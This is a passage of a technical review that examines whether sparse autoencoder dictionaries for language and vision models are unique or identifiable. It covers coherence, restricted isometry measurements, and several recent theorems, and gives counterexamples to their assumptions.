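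If non-negative codes never use both members of a cancelling pair, one can merge each pair into a single latent with a signed coefficient. Each permitted code then corresponds to exactly one signed code in the merged dictionary. If the merged dictionary has spark above $2k$, the sign constraint and the exclusion of cancelling pairs together make the original codes unique, even though the original dictionary has spark 2.

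At current dictionary sizes, merging still does not satisfy the coherence condition. Even if all 4,096 latents in the Pythia-160M SAE formed exactly opposite pairs, the merged dictionary would have 2,048 vectors in 768 dimensions, and the Welch bound would limit the guarantee to $k=18$ instead of 15, which is below the $k=40$ the SAE uses.

### The approximate restricted isometry measure

Nelson and colleagues measured a property closer to the one required for uniqueness when reconstruction is imperfect. Their approximate RIP, on which they also build a theorem, concerns the union of the latents active on two independent inputs. Checking all pairs of inputs would take too much computation, so they instead use a single input and take the $2k$ latents with the largest encoder outputs in absolute value, before the sparsifier removes any. These include the active latents and the inactive ones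 most likely to overlap with them.

Call this group $S$ and let $G_S$ be its Gram matrix, the table of inner products between its vectors. If the vectors were perpendicular, all the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $G_S$ would be 1. The measure is their average squared deviation from 1:

$$R(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i}(\lambda_i-1)^2=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\neq j}\langle d_i,d_j\rangle^2.$$

The right-hand form follows because the squared eigenvalues of $G_S$ add up to the sum of its squared entries. So $R$ is also the sum of a latent's squared cosines with the rest of the group, averaged over the group. The eigenvalues don't need to be computed in practice, since multiplying $G_S$ by a random Gaussian vector gives an unbiased estimate.

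Nelson and colleagues averaged $R$ over inputs for SAEs with 4,096 latents and $k=40$, trained on 768-dimensional activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M and from image patches in DINOv2-Base.

| SAE | $R$, Pythia-160M | $R$, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.183 | 0.163 |
| Signed codes | 0.183 | 0.159 |
| Signed codes, penalty on $R$ | 0.114 | 0.130 |
| Signed codes, penalty on $R$, five-step encoder | 0.132 | 0.137 |

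For 80 random vectors in 768 dimensions, the expected value of $R$ is $79/768=0.103$, close to the roughly 0.10 that Nelson and colleagues found on synthetic data with a random dictionary. The latents that a trained TopK SAE groups together on Pythia-160M therefore overlap nearly twice as much as random vectors, measured by squared cosine. The penalty brings the overlap close to the random level and hardly changes the reconstruction error (0.179, against 0.177 for signed codes without the penalty).

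In the second row, $R$ stayed at 0.183 with signed codes, which is surprising if near-opposite pairs are the main source of overlap. Signed codes remove the reason for having such pairs. Because the group is chosen by absolute value, it would tend to include both members of a pair, and each exactly opposite pair would add 0.025 to $R$. Either few of the pairs had been in these groups, or other overlaps replaced them.

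The root-mean-square distance of the eigenvalues from 1 is $\sqrt{0.183} \approx 0.43$. The RIP constant $\delta$ is the largest distance of any eigenvalue from 1, so it is at least 0.43. It could be much larger. For 80 random vectors, the root-mean-square distance is 0.32, but $\delta$ is about 0.75.

$R$ can be low even when the vectors are linearly dependent. For example, suppose a set of 80 vectors consists of 79 mutually perpendicular vectors and an exact copy of one of them. The eigenvalues are 2, 0 and seventy-eight 1s, so $R$ is only 0.025, far lower than any value in the table. But $\delta$ is 1, and the coefficients of the two identical vectors are impossible to separate. For a group of this size, linear independence is guaranteed only when $R$ is below about 0.0127. The penalised SAE on Pythia-160M has an $R$ nine times that threshold.

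The lower bound on $\delta$ limits what the stability theorem can guarantee. With a typical reconstruction error of 0.41 and $\delta=0.43$, the theorem allows two codes for the same activation to differ by up to 1.08, which is more than the length of the activation. For the penalised SAE, the limit is 1.04. The penalty makes the dictionary better conditioned, but reconstruction error is now the larger obstacle to a useful guarantee.

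### How often latents are active

Uniqueness of the dictionary also depends on how often latents are active and in what combinations. The latents' activation densities add up to $k$, so the average density is $k/m$. This is 1.0% for the Pythia-160M SAE of Nelson and colleagues, 0.4% for the GPT-2 SAE in the earlier table, and 2.0% for the one on Gemma-2 2B. An SAE that Miller and colleagues used, with 65,536 latents and $k=20$, averages 0.03%.

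There is no agreed value of $k$. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares dictionaries 4, 8 and 16 times as wide as the activations, with about 32, 64 and 128 active latents respectively. The average density stays constant, but the wider SAEs are further from meeting the coherence guarantee, because the largest $k$ it can cover hardly changes with dictionary width. Even with the lowest possible coherence, meeting the guarantee would require activations with about 3,000, 14,000 and 61,000 dimensions respectively.

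Average activation density can hide large differences between latents. In the digit experiment, Costa and colleagues found that latents within the ReLU SAE were active about equally often, as were those within the matching pursuit SAE. With TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK (a variant that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch), some latents were rarely active and others very often. All the one-pass SAEs also learned a latent that looked like the negative of the bias vector, and it was the most frequently active latent in the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. These results are for small images, and the densities in a language model could be quite different.

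If a latent is active on every input, the data can't determine the zero point of its coefficient, because adding a constant $c$ to the coefficient and subtracting $c\,d$ from the decoder bias, where $d$ is the latent's decoder direction, leaves every reconstruction unchanged. A latent that points opposite to the bias comes close to this ambiguity if it is active often enough.

Very dense latents also make other latents harder to identify. Nelson and colleagues assume that, for each latent, two independent inputs sometimes share only that latent. A single always-active latent makes this impossible for all the others, and latents that are very dense but not always active make it rare. If ten latents were each active on 90% of inputs, independently, only about one pair of inputs in 16 million would share none of the ten.

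At most $k$ latents can be active on every input, and at most $2k$ can be active on at least half of all inputs, so the great majority must be sparse. But a few dense latents are enough to violate the assumption.

### Lowering coherence by a penalty or by construction

Miller and colleagues tried to reduce overlap across the whole dictionary. They further trained a TopK SAE for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the one with 65,536 latents and $k=20$, with a penalty on the sum of squared cosines. Then they froze the dictionary, inserted the SAE into the model and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematics problems.

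As the researchers strengthened the penalty, the sum of squared cosines fell steadily, and accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, did not change significantly. Editing individual latents became more reliable. When they replaced the latent for one first name with the latent for another, the new name appeared correctly in 74.9% of answers at the strongest penalty, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. Two measures of side effects also improved at the strongest penalty, but at the two weaker settings they were mostly worse than with no penalty.

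Passing the coherence test is at least possible at this size, because the Welch bound is 0.0205 and $k=20$ requires a coherence below 0.0256. But the penalty is poorly suited to getting there. Each training step applies it to 1,024 randomly chosen latents, which form about 524,000 pairs. If the vectors were random, these pairs would contribute about 227 to the sum, while an exact duplicate pair would contribute 1. The penalty separates closer pairs more strongly, but any particular pair is sampled only about once in 4,096 steps. A few near-duplicates could therefore remain with almost no effect on the reported loss.

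Low coherence is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary, so Miller and colleagues overstate the case when they write that high coherence makes a canonical dictionary impossible to find. Their results also come from a language model they fine-tuned to suit the dictionary, and the original model's features may not have been this close to perpendicular.

A dictionary can also be built to have low coherence without using any data. A Hadamard matrix has perpendicular columns, and in 1,024 dimensions their entries are all $\pm1/32$ after scaling to unit length. Combining these columns with the coordinate vectors gives a dictionary of 2,048 vectors with a coherence of exactly $1/32$, so every code with up to 16 active latents is unique. This holds for any network, including one whose features point in entirely different directions, so low coherence alone is not evidence that a dictionary matches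 a network's features.

### The claim that language models have "atoms"

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that trained dictionaries meet the classical conditions, in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, taken at the last token of about 20,000 names of people, places and other entities. The SAEs explained 99.9% of the variance in the activations. In a comparison of training data, the codes had only 8 to 10 active latents on average. The researchers call the dictionary vectors atoms and give them a "stability" score of 99.85%.

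The score is based on the usual coherence condition but replaces both quantities in it with quantiles. Let $\mu_q$ be a value that a fraction $q$ of latent pairs do not exceed, and $K_q$ a number of active latents that a fraction $q$ of the codes do not exceed. The score is the largest $q$ for which

$$\mu_q<\frac{1}{2K_q-1}.$$

The theorem requires this inequality to hold for the maximum ($q=1$). On Gemma 2 2B the average score was 99.74%, so 0.26% of pairs could violate the condition. In a dictionary of 9,216 latents, that would be 110,000 pairs, or 24 for each latent. Hu and colleagues describe the result as 99.85% of atoms meeting the condition, but the score is calculated over pairs and codes, so every atom could still violate the condition with some partner. Comparing two nine-term codes involves 18 latents. If the violating pairs were spread at random, about a third of all groups of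 that size would contain at least one.

Random vectors also score well. In 2,304 dimensions with ten active latents, the threshold is $1/19$, and about 98.8% of random pairs are below it. With 50 active latents, the same random dictionary would score only 37%. The score depends heavily on how many latents are active, which complicates the comparison with existing SAEs (68.2%) and individual neurons (0.5%).

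Hu and colleagues measure angles with a modified inner product, $\langle x,y\rangle = x^{\top}(DD^{\top})^{-1}y$. This is valid for testing uniqueness because it is equivalent to applying an invertible linear map to the whole space, which cannot change whether two codes give the same point. But the map is computed from the dictionary itself and makes all the nonzero eigenvalues of the Gram matrix equal, which minimises the average squared cosine when the vectors have equal lengths. The vectors in almost any dictionary would look close to perpendicular on average after this map.

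The near-perfect reconstruction may also be partly due to memorisation of the training examples. In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues found that reconstruction was accurate only when the dictionary was large enough for the number of activations. They conclude that more data contains more atoms, but partial memorisation would produce the same result. They varied the dictionary size in units of 9,216 latents, and the SAEs in the main experiment were "4×". If that means four such units, the dictionary for Gemma 2 2B had 36,864 latents for about 20,000 activations, enough to give every activation its own latent. The codes used more than one latent, so the SAE did not simply represent each activation with a single latent of its own, but a test on entities left out of training would be needed to distinguish reusable features from partial memorisation.

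### Conditions that remain unmeasured

Most of the SAEs here cannot satisfy the coherence condition because their $k$ is too large. Where $k$ is small enough, as in the vision SAEs or the atoms experiment, the reported averages, rankings and quantiles don't show that any trained dictionary satisfies it. The maximum cosine takes little compute to calculate, since even 65,536 latents have only about two billion pairs.

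Assessing approximate RIP still requires the smallest eigenvalue. Nelson and colleagues report the average squared deviation, which gives a lower bound on $\delta$, but approximate uniqueness requires an upper bound. At $k=40$, the Gram matrix for a pair of inputs is only 80 by 80, so one could compute the smallest eigenvalue for millions of pairs and report its distribution. A value near zero would identify specific latents whose coefficients are not separately determined.

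Verifying full RIP or computing the exact spark is still infeasible for a large dictionary. The conditions on the data are easier to check, because the codes an SAE already produces are enough to count how often two inputs share exactly one latent and how often the latents in each pair are active separately.

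## Theorems on when a sparse autoencoder recovers true features

The classical theorems apply to dictionaries and sparse codes regardless of how they were found. Newer results address SAEs specifically, including the one-pass encoder and, in one case, the training algorithm. Some give conditions for recovering the features that generated the activations, while others give conditions only for two SAEs to agree. Below, $F$ is the number of true features, and $n$, $m$ and $k$ keep their earlier meanings.

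### The round-trip argument

Song and colleagues want to show that TopK SAEs learn the same dictionary in every training run. They make no assumption about how the network produced the activations. Their central assumption is a round-trip property: if one decodes any $k$-term code and encodes the result, the same code comes back. With $E$ for the encoder and $D$ for the dictionary,

$$E(Dz)=z \quad\text{for every } z \text{ with } \|z\|_0\le k.$$

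This property implies that the spark is greater than $2k$. If the spark is $2k$ or less, some point has two different $k$-term codes. The encoder can return only one, so it fails to recover the other. If two dictionaries both satisfy the spark condition and exactly reconstruct the same sufficiently varied data, the theorem of Hillar and Sommer implies that they are equal up to order and scale.

Song and colleagues add two conditions to derive the round trip $E(Dz)=z$ from training. The SAE must reconstruct every training activation exactly, and every possible $k$-term code must be the code of some training activation. If $z$ is the code of $x$, exact reconstruction gives $Dz=x$, so $E(Dz)=E(x)=z$.

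Training pushes $DE(x)$ towards $x$, but only on the data. At best, this makes the round trip hold for codes that the encoder outputs, whereas the proof requires it for all codes. The earlier plane example, with $d_3$ on the diagonal between $d_1$ and $d_2$, is a counterexample. Suppose the data come from the positive quadrant, and the encoder uses $d_1$ and $d_3$ when the first coordinate is larger and $d_2$ and $d_3$ otherwise. Every reconstruction is exact, every latent is used, and every code that occurs is unchanged by the round trip. But the spark is 3, and $k=2$ requires a spark greater than 4.

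Song and colleagues concede that one cannot use a finite dataset to verify the condition on codes. In fact, no finite dataset can satisfy it, because the coefficients vary continuously and there are infinitely many codes.

There is a more basic obstacle, which more data would not remove. Let $w_i$ be the encoder weights of latent $i$, and suppose that latents $i$ and $j$ are active together. The encoder's output for latent $i$ is

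$$w_i\cdot(z_i d_i+z_j d_j)+\text{constant},$$

and the round trip requires this to equal $z_i$ whatever the value of $z_j$. So $w_i$ must be perpendicular to $d_j$, and $w_i\cdot d_i$ must be 1. If this holds for every pair, the encoder matrix times the dictionary is the $m\times m$ identity matrix, which has rank $m$. But that product passes through an $n$-dimensional space and has rank at most $n$. An SAE with a one-pass encoder and more latents than dimensions therefore never has the round-trip property for $k\ge2$. The implication that Song and colleagues prove is correct, but its premise is impossible for the SAEs they want to explain. An encoder that searched for the best sparse code could satisfy it.

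A weaker version of the problem arises when reconstruction only has to be exact on the data. If the coefficients vary freely, $w_i$ must be perpendicular to the dictionary vector of every latent that is ever active alongside latent $i$. In 768 dimensions, no nonzero $w_i$ can satisfy this if those dictionary vectors include 768 linearly independent ones. Some reconstruction error is then unavoidable even if the activations are perfectly sparse.

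The spark condition is also the least demanding part of the argument, since almost every dictionary of the usual sizes satisfies it. The agreement between runs comes from exact reconstruction and varied data. Exact reconstruction with $k$ latents assumes that each activation is a sum of $k$ directions from a fixed set, but typical reconstruction errors are about 0.41 of an activation's length, which is far from exact.

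### One feature per input

Another approach is to start from known features and determine whether the SAE finds them. In *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that each of the $F$ features in $x$ is absent with probability $S$, independently of the others, and otherwise has a positive value. The activation is $Wx$, where the weights $W$ come from a trained toy model of superposition and $F>n$. The SAE has no biases, uses the same weights for encoding and decoding, and minimises reconstruction error with no sparsity penalty.

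Their theorems concern the limit as $S$ tends to 1. With at least $F$ latents, the dictionary made of the columns of $W$, with any extra latents unused, minimises the loss. They state that this minimum is unique when there are exactly $F$ latents, which must mean unique up to the order of the latents.

The proof rests on the fact that very sparse inputs almost never combine features. Given that an input has any feature at all, the probability that it has exactly one is

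$$\frac{F S^{F-1}(1-S)}{1-S^F},$$

which tends to 1. Each activation is then a multiple of a single feature direction. TopK with $k=1$ finds the right latent. ReLU does so only if no two feature directions have a positive cosine, because otherwise a neighbouring latent becomes active too. At most $2n$ directions in $n$ dimensions can satisfy this, so the condition excludes the pentagon described earlier, and in 768 dimensions it allows no more than 1,536 features.

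The uniqueness theorem is also false for ReLU as stated. A counterexample has four features in the plane, with directions $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The dictionary of these directions reconstructs every point exactly, and so does the same dictionary rotated by 45 degrees. The rotated SAE represents the feature $(1,0)$ with two latents at 0.71 each, and its loss is zero at every level of sparsity. Only a sparsity penalty would distinguish the two dictionaries here, although Cui and colleagues remark that one is unnecessary. The L1 norm of the code for this feature is 1 with the true dictionary and 1.41 with the rotated one. Under TopK with $k=1$, the rotated dictionary fails to reconstruct the features, and the theorem holds.

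The remaining result is essentially the one-term case of the classical theorem, which is far from how people use SAEs. For 95% of non-empty inputs to contain a single feature, inputs must have about 0.1 features on average. About 90% of inputs would then contain no feature, and with 4,096 features, each would be absent from 99.998% of inputs. If 40 features are active on average, the share of inputs with exactly one is about $10^{-16}$.

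Cui and colleagues also call extreme sparsity necessary, and support this with an example of three features in two dimensions:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad x=(1,1,0).$$

The activation is $(1,1)$, and its inner products with the three feature directions are 1, 1 and −1. Both ReLU and TopK with $k=2$ turn these into $(1,1,0)$, which is the correct answer. The paper gives the output as $(1,0,0)$, but only TopK with $k=1$ produces that, and only if it breaks the tie in favour of the first latent.

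The second and third features point in opposite directions, so they cancel on the input $x=(0,1,1)$. The activation is zero, and no encoder could tell that either feature was active. Whenever $F>n$ and the features activate independently, all of them are occasionally active together, and different combinations of values then give the same activation. Perfect recovery of every input is therefore impossible for any $S$ below 1. This is a very strict standard, though. All $F$ features are active together with probability $(1-S)^F$, and failing to recover a few inputs need not prevent the rest of the data from determining the dictionary.

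The cancelling pair also shows that the SAE's loss doesn't measure every error in the features. If the dictionary is correct and the code is $\hat x$, the reconstruction error is $\|W(x-\hat x)\|^2$, so a mistake that $W$ maps to zero adds nothing to the loss. For $x=(0,1,1)$ and a code of all zeros, the loss is 0 although the squared error in the features is 2. Cui and colleagues propose giving the coordinates of the activation different weights in the loss, which can bring it closer to the error in the features, but a mistake that $W$ maps to zero still adds nothing under any weights.

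The first version of the paper led with conditions under which SAEs are identifiable, but a later version, retitled *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, leads with the finding that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse.

### Features that rarely occur together

Inputs can contain several features and still reveal them if the combinations vary enough. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, work this out without assuming that anyone knows the number of features. They write the activations as $X=HV$, where each row of $V$ is a feature direction and each row of $H$ holds one input's non-negative coefficients, scaled to length 1. They assume that:

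- each input has at most $s$ features, and $s$ stays fixed as $F$ grows;
- a feature's average coefficient, when it is present, does not shrink towards zero;
- the cosines between different features tend to zero;
- $\rho$ is far below $1/\sqrt F$, where $\rho$ is the largest share of any feature's inputs on which some other particular feature is also present.

Under these conditions, they prove identifiability up to splitting. Another dictionary that fits the same data may have more than $F$ vectors, but one can sort them into separate groups, one for each feature, so that a non-negative combination of each group points almost exactly along that feature. The $\varepsilon$ in "$\varepsilon$-identifiability" is the gap between 1 and the cosine similarity of the combination and the feature, and it tends to zero as $F$ grows. If the other dictionary has exactly $F$ vectors, each group has one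 member, and the two dictionaries are nearly the same up to order and scale.

The proof approximately inverts $H$. Roughly, it averages the activations that contain feature $i$, giving more weight to those where the feature's coefficient is large. Feature $i$ contributes to all of these activations, while any other feature contributes to at most a fraction $\rho$ of them. The contributions of the other features, of which there are up to $F$, are nearly perpendicular to one another, so their sum has a length of at most about $\rho\sqrt F$ relative to feature $i$. If $\rho$ is far below $1/\sqrt F$, the average points nearly along feature $i$. Any other dictionary that fits the data must produce the same average from a non-negative combination of its own vectors.

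For 4,096 features the threshold is 0.0156. If 40 of them were active at random on each input, a given feature would be present on 0.95% of the inputs that have another given feature. That is more than half the threshold, so it is hardly "far below" it. Real features are unlikely to be this independent. In a network with features for "cat" and "animal", the "animal" feature would be present on nearly all inputs that have the "cat" feature, and $\rho$ would be close to 1. Even a feature that is independent of the others raises $\rho$ to about 0.1 if it is present on a tenth of all inputs.

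The theorem also applies to feature splitting less broadly than its name suggests, because it compares only dictionaries that meet all the conditions, including small cosines. If an SAE splits a feature into several latents that point in similar directions, the theorem does not cover its dictionary. Alternative dictionaries must also reconstruct the data exactly, as in the round-trip argument.

### Bias adaptation

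Identifiability means that the data determine the features, but it does not guarantee that training finds them. Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a training method called bias adaptation. Each latent has a target activation density. The method lowers the bias of a latent that is active too often and raises the bias of one that is hardly ever active. This controls sparsity directly, without an L1 penalty or a fixed $k$.

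The target matters because a latent tends to learn features whose frequency suits its target. For example, with three equal coefficients per input, the theory covers a feature present on 0.1% of inputs if the target is well inside the range from 0.1% to 1%. The version for language models therefore divides the latents into groups with different targets.

The guarantee applies to a much simpler procedure. The feature directions are random Gaussian vectors, all features are about equally common, and only the weights change during training. The bias stays fixed, so the proof doesn't cover bias adaptation. This makes little difference in the model, where the encoder's values before the activation function stay approximately Gaussian, so a fixed bias fixes the density. The SAE's output is also scaled almost to zero, which makes each latent learn independently of the others.

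The proof begins with enough random latents that, for every feature, at least one starts out much better aligned with it than with any other feature. The negative bias keeps this latent inactive on most inputs that lack the feature. The latent's gradient is a weighted sum of the inputs on which it is active. In this sum, the contributions of the shared feature add up, while those of other features largely average out. After a fixed number of steps, with high probability, every feature has a latent whose cosine similarity with it is close to 1.

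The number of latents this takes is enormous. If $p$ is the target density, the requirement is roughly

$$m\;\ge\;F\left(\frac1p\right)^{1/h^2},$$

where $h$ is a coefficient that the feature reaches on a reasonable share of its inputs. With $s$ equal coefficients, $1/h^2=s$. One of the simulations in the paper has 384 features, three per input, and a target of 1%. The formula asks for 384 million latents, and Chen and colleagues used 1,024. At 40 equal coefficients it would ask for more than $10^{80}$. Features that are sometimes strong need far fewer: if a feature's coefficient exceeds one half often enough, the exponent is below 4.

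Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to interactions between latents, which the proof leaves out. In ordinary training, once one latent has learned a feature, the reconstruction accounts for that feature, and the rest of the input no longer pulls other latents towards it. In their simulations, recovery falls sharply as $\rho$ approaches $1/\sqrt F$, which suggests that the co-occurrence condition is closer to the truth than the width condition.

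Even where it applies, the guarantee is only that every feature has a matching latent, and most latents may not match any feature. With 384 features among 384 million latents, a researcher could not tell which latents matched features, and two runs that both contained every feature could still have a low matched cosine similarity.

### When two trained SAEs must agree

The theorem of Nelson and colleagues does without true features altogether. It guarantees that two SAEs trained on the same distribution nearly agree, in both dictionary and codes, under these conditions:

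- both SAEs reconstruct every input to within an error $\epsilon$;
- both SAEs satisfy approximate RIP with a constant $\delta<1$;
- for each latent, some two inputs have only that latent in common;
- among inputs with the same active latents, the coefficients vary in all $k$ directions.

The proof first matches groups of latents and then single latents. Suppose $k$ inputs share one group of active latents in the first SAE and one group in the second. Both SAEs reconstruct these inputs closely, so if the coefficients are varied enough, the two groups of dictionary vectors must span nearly the same subspace. If two groups in the first SAE have only latent $i$ in common, the matching groups in the second SAE must also have exactly one latent in common, because approximate RIP keeps the subspaces from overlapping in any other way. This shared latent is the match for latent $i$. The rest of the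 proof shows that the match does not depend on the choice of groups and that no two latents have the same match.

The bound on the distance between a latent's vector $d_i$ and its match $d'_i$, with the sign chosen suitably, is

$$\|d_i-d'_i\|\;\le\;2\left(1+\frac2\alpha\right)\frac{2\sqrt k\,\epsilon}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}},\qquad \alpha=\sqrt{1-\left(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^2}.$$

Here $\zeta$ measures how varied the coefficients are. It is the smallest singular value guaranteed by the proof for a matrix of $k$ codes that share their active latents in both SAEs. The bound on the codes has a similar form, and both bounds go to zero as $\epsilon$ does.

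The theorem applies only if the error is small enough to begin with:

$$\epsilon\;\le\;\frac{\zeta(1-\delta)\,\alpha}{8\sqrt k\,(\alpha+2)}.$$

Even for a perfectly conditioned dictionary ($\delta=0$, $\alpha=1$) with $k=40$, this condition requires $\epsilon\le\zeta/152$. For activations of length 1, $\zeta$ cannot be much above 1, so the error must be below about 0.007 on every input. The typical error of the TopK SAE on Pythia-160M is about 60 times this limit, and its worst error over all inputs must be larger.

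The proof guarantees only a far lower value of $\zeta$. Inputs with the same active latents in the first SAE could be divided among all $3.2\times10^{96}$ possible groups in the second, so only a tiny fraction of them are guaranteed to share a group. For 4,096 latents, $k=40$ and activations of length 1, the explicit formula gives a $\zeta$ below $10^{-4000}$. This is a worst case, like the sample counts in the classical theorem. The real $\zeta$ could be many orders of magnitude larger if inputs that share their active latents in one SAE usually share them in the other. Nelson and colleagues do not estimate $\zeta$ for a trained SAE. They also do not report the largest reconstruction error or an upper bound on $\delta$, so the theorem currently gives no numerical guarantee for any of their SAEs.

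When Nelson and colleagues formalised the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, they found that their original assumption about varied coefficients was too weak. It required $k$ varied inputs with the same active latents in the first SAE, but the proof also requires those inputs to have the same active latents in the second SAE. They now assume that the coefficients spread over a region of positive volume, where their probability density stays above a positive constant. Lean has verified the final bounds, but not the step that derives a varied batch from this assumption.

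No language model strictly meets the new version of the assumption. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a limited context can receive only finitely many inputs, so its activations are separate points with no volume. The assumption may still be a good approximation where the points are dense enough.

### The general framework

In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) treat concept extraction as identifying a generative model, which consists of a distribution over concepts and a rule that turns concepts into activations. If two models produce the same activations, going from concepts to activations with the first and back to concepts with the second gives a map between concepts. This map must turn one permitted distribution of concepts into another and be compatible with the permitted rules. Squires and Ravikumar prove that if only reorderings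 and rescalings meet both conditions, the concepts are identifiable up to order and scale.

For linear decoders with spark above $2k$ and $k$-term codes that cover every combination of concepts, this reduces to the classical result. The map must send each group of $k$ concepts to another group of $k$, and intersecting the groups identifies single concepts, much as in Nelson and colleagues' proof. The framework assumes the complete distribution of activations is known, so it gives no sample counts.

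The framework's classical conclusion still holds if the activations are exact sparse sums plus independent Gaussian noise with a known covariance, so non-zero error does not in principle rule out identifiability. But an SAE's errors would have to behave like such noise, and the method would have to match the whole distribution of activations, whereas an SAE minimises only its squared error. Squires and Ravikumar note that the usual class of SAE models, which places no condition on spark, lacks the guarantee. They leave open what happens when no model in the class fits the activations.

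| Result | Features or dictionary | Reconstruction | Variety of the data | Conclusion | Where real SAEs depart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip | Encoding undoes decoding for all $k$-term codes | Exact | Every $k$-term code occurs | Runs agree | Impossible for a one-pass encoder if $m>n$ and $k\ge2$ |
| One feature per input | Independent features, almost always absent | Minimum of the expected loss | Each feature occurs alone | True features, for TopK with $k=1$ | Tens of latents active at once |
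| Low co-occurrence | Cosines near zero, $F$ unknown | Exact | $\rho$ far below $1/\sqrt F$ | True features, up to splitting | Related features occur together |
| Bias adaptation | Random directions, about equally common | No requirement | As for low co-occurrence | Every feature has a matching latent | Far too few latents |
| Approximate RIP | $\delta<1$ on the latents of any two inputs | Error below a small limit on every input | Pairs of inputs isolate each latent, coefficients vary | Runs nearly agree | Error at least 60 times too large |
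| Spark-constrained model | Spark above $2k$ | Exact, or known Gaussian noise | Every combination of $k$ concepts occurs | True concepts, up to order and scale | Training does not fit the whole distribution |

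## Theorems on when the dictionary or the codes are not unique

Two SAEs can learn the same dictionary and still give the same activation different codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that this happens for some dictionaries whenever $k\ge2$. Given any continuous encoder for such a dictionary, they construct a second continuous encoder that reconstructs every activation equally well but activates different latents on some of them.

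### One dictionary, two sets of codes

The construction relies on two pairs of latents that span the same plane. A version with $k=2$ uses the dictionary

$$d_1=(1,0),\quad d_2=(0,1),\quad d_3=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(2,1),\quad d_4=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(1,2).$$

Every code in this table reconstructs its activation exactly:

| Activation | Using $d_1$ and $d_2$ | Using $d_3$ and $d_4$ | Non-negative alternative |
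|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,3)$ | $3d_1+3d_2$ | $2.24d_3+2.24d_4$ | $2.24d_3+2.24d_4$ |
| $(3,1)$ | $3d_1+d_2$ | $3.73d_3-0.75d_4$ | $d_1+2.24d_3$ |
| $(1,3)$ | $d_1+3d_2$ | $-0.75d_3+3.73d_4$ | $d_2+2.24d_4$ |

If the SAE allows signed codes, a one-pass encoder can produce either of the first two sets of codes by setting its weights for the other pair of latents to zero. The two resulting SAEs have a matched cosine similarity of 1, although they never activate the same latent.

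The codes in the last column have no negative coefficients and change continuously with the activation, but no one-pass encoder can compute them, because the formula for $d_3$'s coefficient differs between regions of the plane. An L1 penalty would favour these codes. For example, the L1 norm for $(3,1)$ is 3.24, compared with 4 using $d_1$ and $d_2$. TopK has no penalty that would favour one code over the other.

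The theorem shows that agreement on the dictionary does not guarantee agreement on the codes. It is less informative about trained SAEs, because the proof uses an extreme dictionary whose vectors all lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace. For the Pythia-160M SAE, that would mean 4,096 vectors covering only 40 of 768 dimensions. The second encoder also uses the same $k$ latents for every activation. But two pairs of latents that span the same plane are enough for milder ambiguity, and if reconstruction is imperfect, the planes only need to be nearly the same.

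### Reconstruction alone does not determine the dictionary

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, study ambiguity in the dictionary. Their theory covers SAEs, transcoders (which predict a network component's output from its input) and crosscoders (which reconstruct the activations of several layers from one shared code). All three encode an input $x$ and decode a target $y$, with $y=x$ for an SAE.

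Like Cui and colleagues, they assume independent features so sparse that almost every non-empty input contains only one. If feature $j$ has direction $u_j$ in the input and $v_j$ in the target, the loss is then approximately

$$\sum_j c_j\,\|v_j-D\,\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}u_j)\|^2,$$

where $c_j$ depends on how often and how strongly the feature occurs. Tang and colleagues show that this loss is piecewise biconvex. Within a region where the same latents respond to the same features, it is convex in the decoder for a fixed encoder, and convex in the encoder for a fixed decoder, but it need not be convex in both together. The function $(1-ab)^2$ is a simple example. It is a parabola in $a$ for any fixed nonzero $b$, yet it has a whole curve of minima, $ab=1$.

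The approximate loss is zero exactly when $v_j=D\,\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}u_j)$ for every feature, and many dictionaries can satisfy this. Suppose an SAE has two latents and the features are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The dictionary vectors $(2,-1)/\sqrt5$ and $(-1,2)/\sqrt5$ also work, because

$$(1,0)=1.49\,\frac{(2,-1)}{\sqrt5}+0.75\,\frac{(-1,2)}{\sqrt5},$$

and the same holds for $(0,1)$ with the coefficients exchanged. A ReLU encoder can compute these codes for every non-negative combination of the two features, so the loss is zero, but each latent responds to both features.

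This example has equal numbers of latents and features, so its ambiguity cannot come from having more latents than features, the cause Tang and colleagues give. The loss contains no sparsity penalty, as with the rotated dictionary that refuted Cui and colleagues' uniqueness theorem for ReLU. An L1 penalty or TopK with $k=1$ would favour the true dictionary. With $k=64$ and a single feature present, though, 63 latents would be available for alternative codes.

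The theorem shows that reconstruction alone does not guarantee a unique solution. It does not show that sparse solutions are ambiguous, which would be a stronger claim. The paper's synthetic benchmark has 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions. A ReLU SAE with about 2,800 active latents per input recovered none of these features, while a TopK SAE with $k=32$ recovered all of them.

The benchmark is also far from the theory's single-feature limit. Each feature is active in 1% of samples, so a sample has ten active features on average. Only about 0.04% of samples have exactly one active feature, so the approximate loss describes almost none of the data.

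### Feature anchoring

Tang and colleagues propose reducing the ambiguity with feature anchoring, which adds a penalty for moving the encoder weights and dictionary vectors of some latents away from directions known in advance. They say this restores identifiability and support the claim with experiments, but they don't prove a uniqueness theorem for it.

Anchoring only part of the dictionary does not generally restore uniqueness. If an SAE has four latents for four perpendicular features and two of the latents are anchored, the other two can still mix the remaining features exactly as in the example above. Anchoring three of the four would leave only one possible direction for the last latent.

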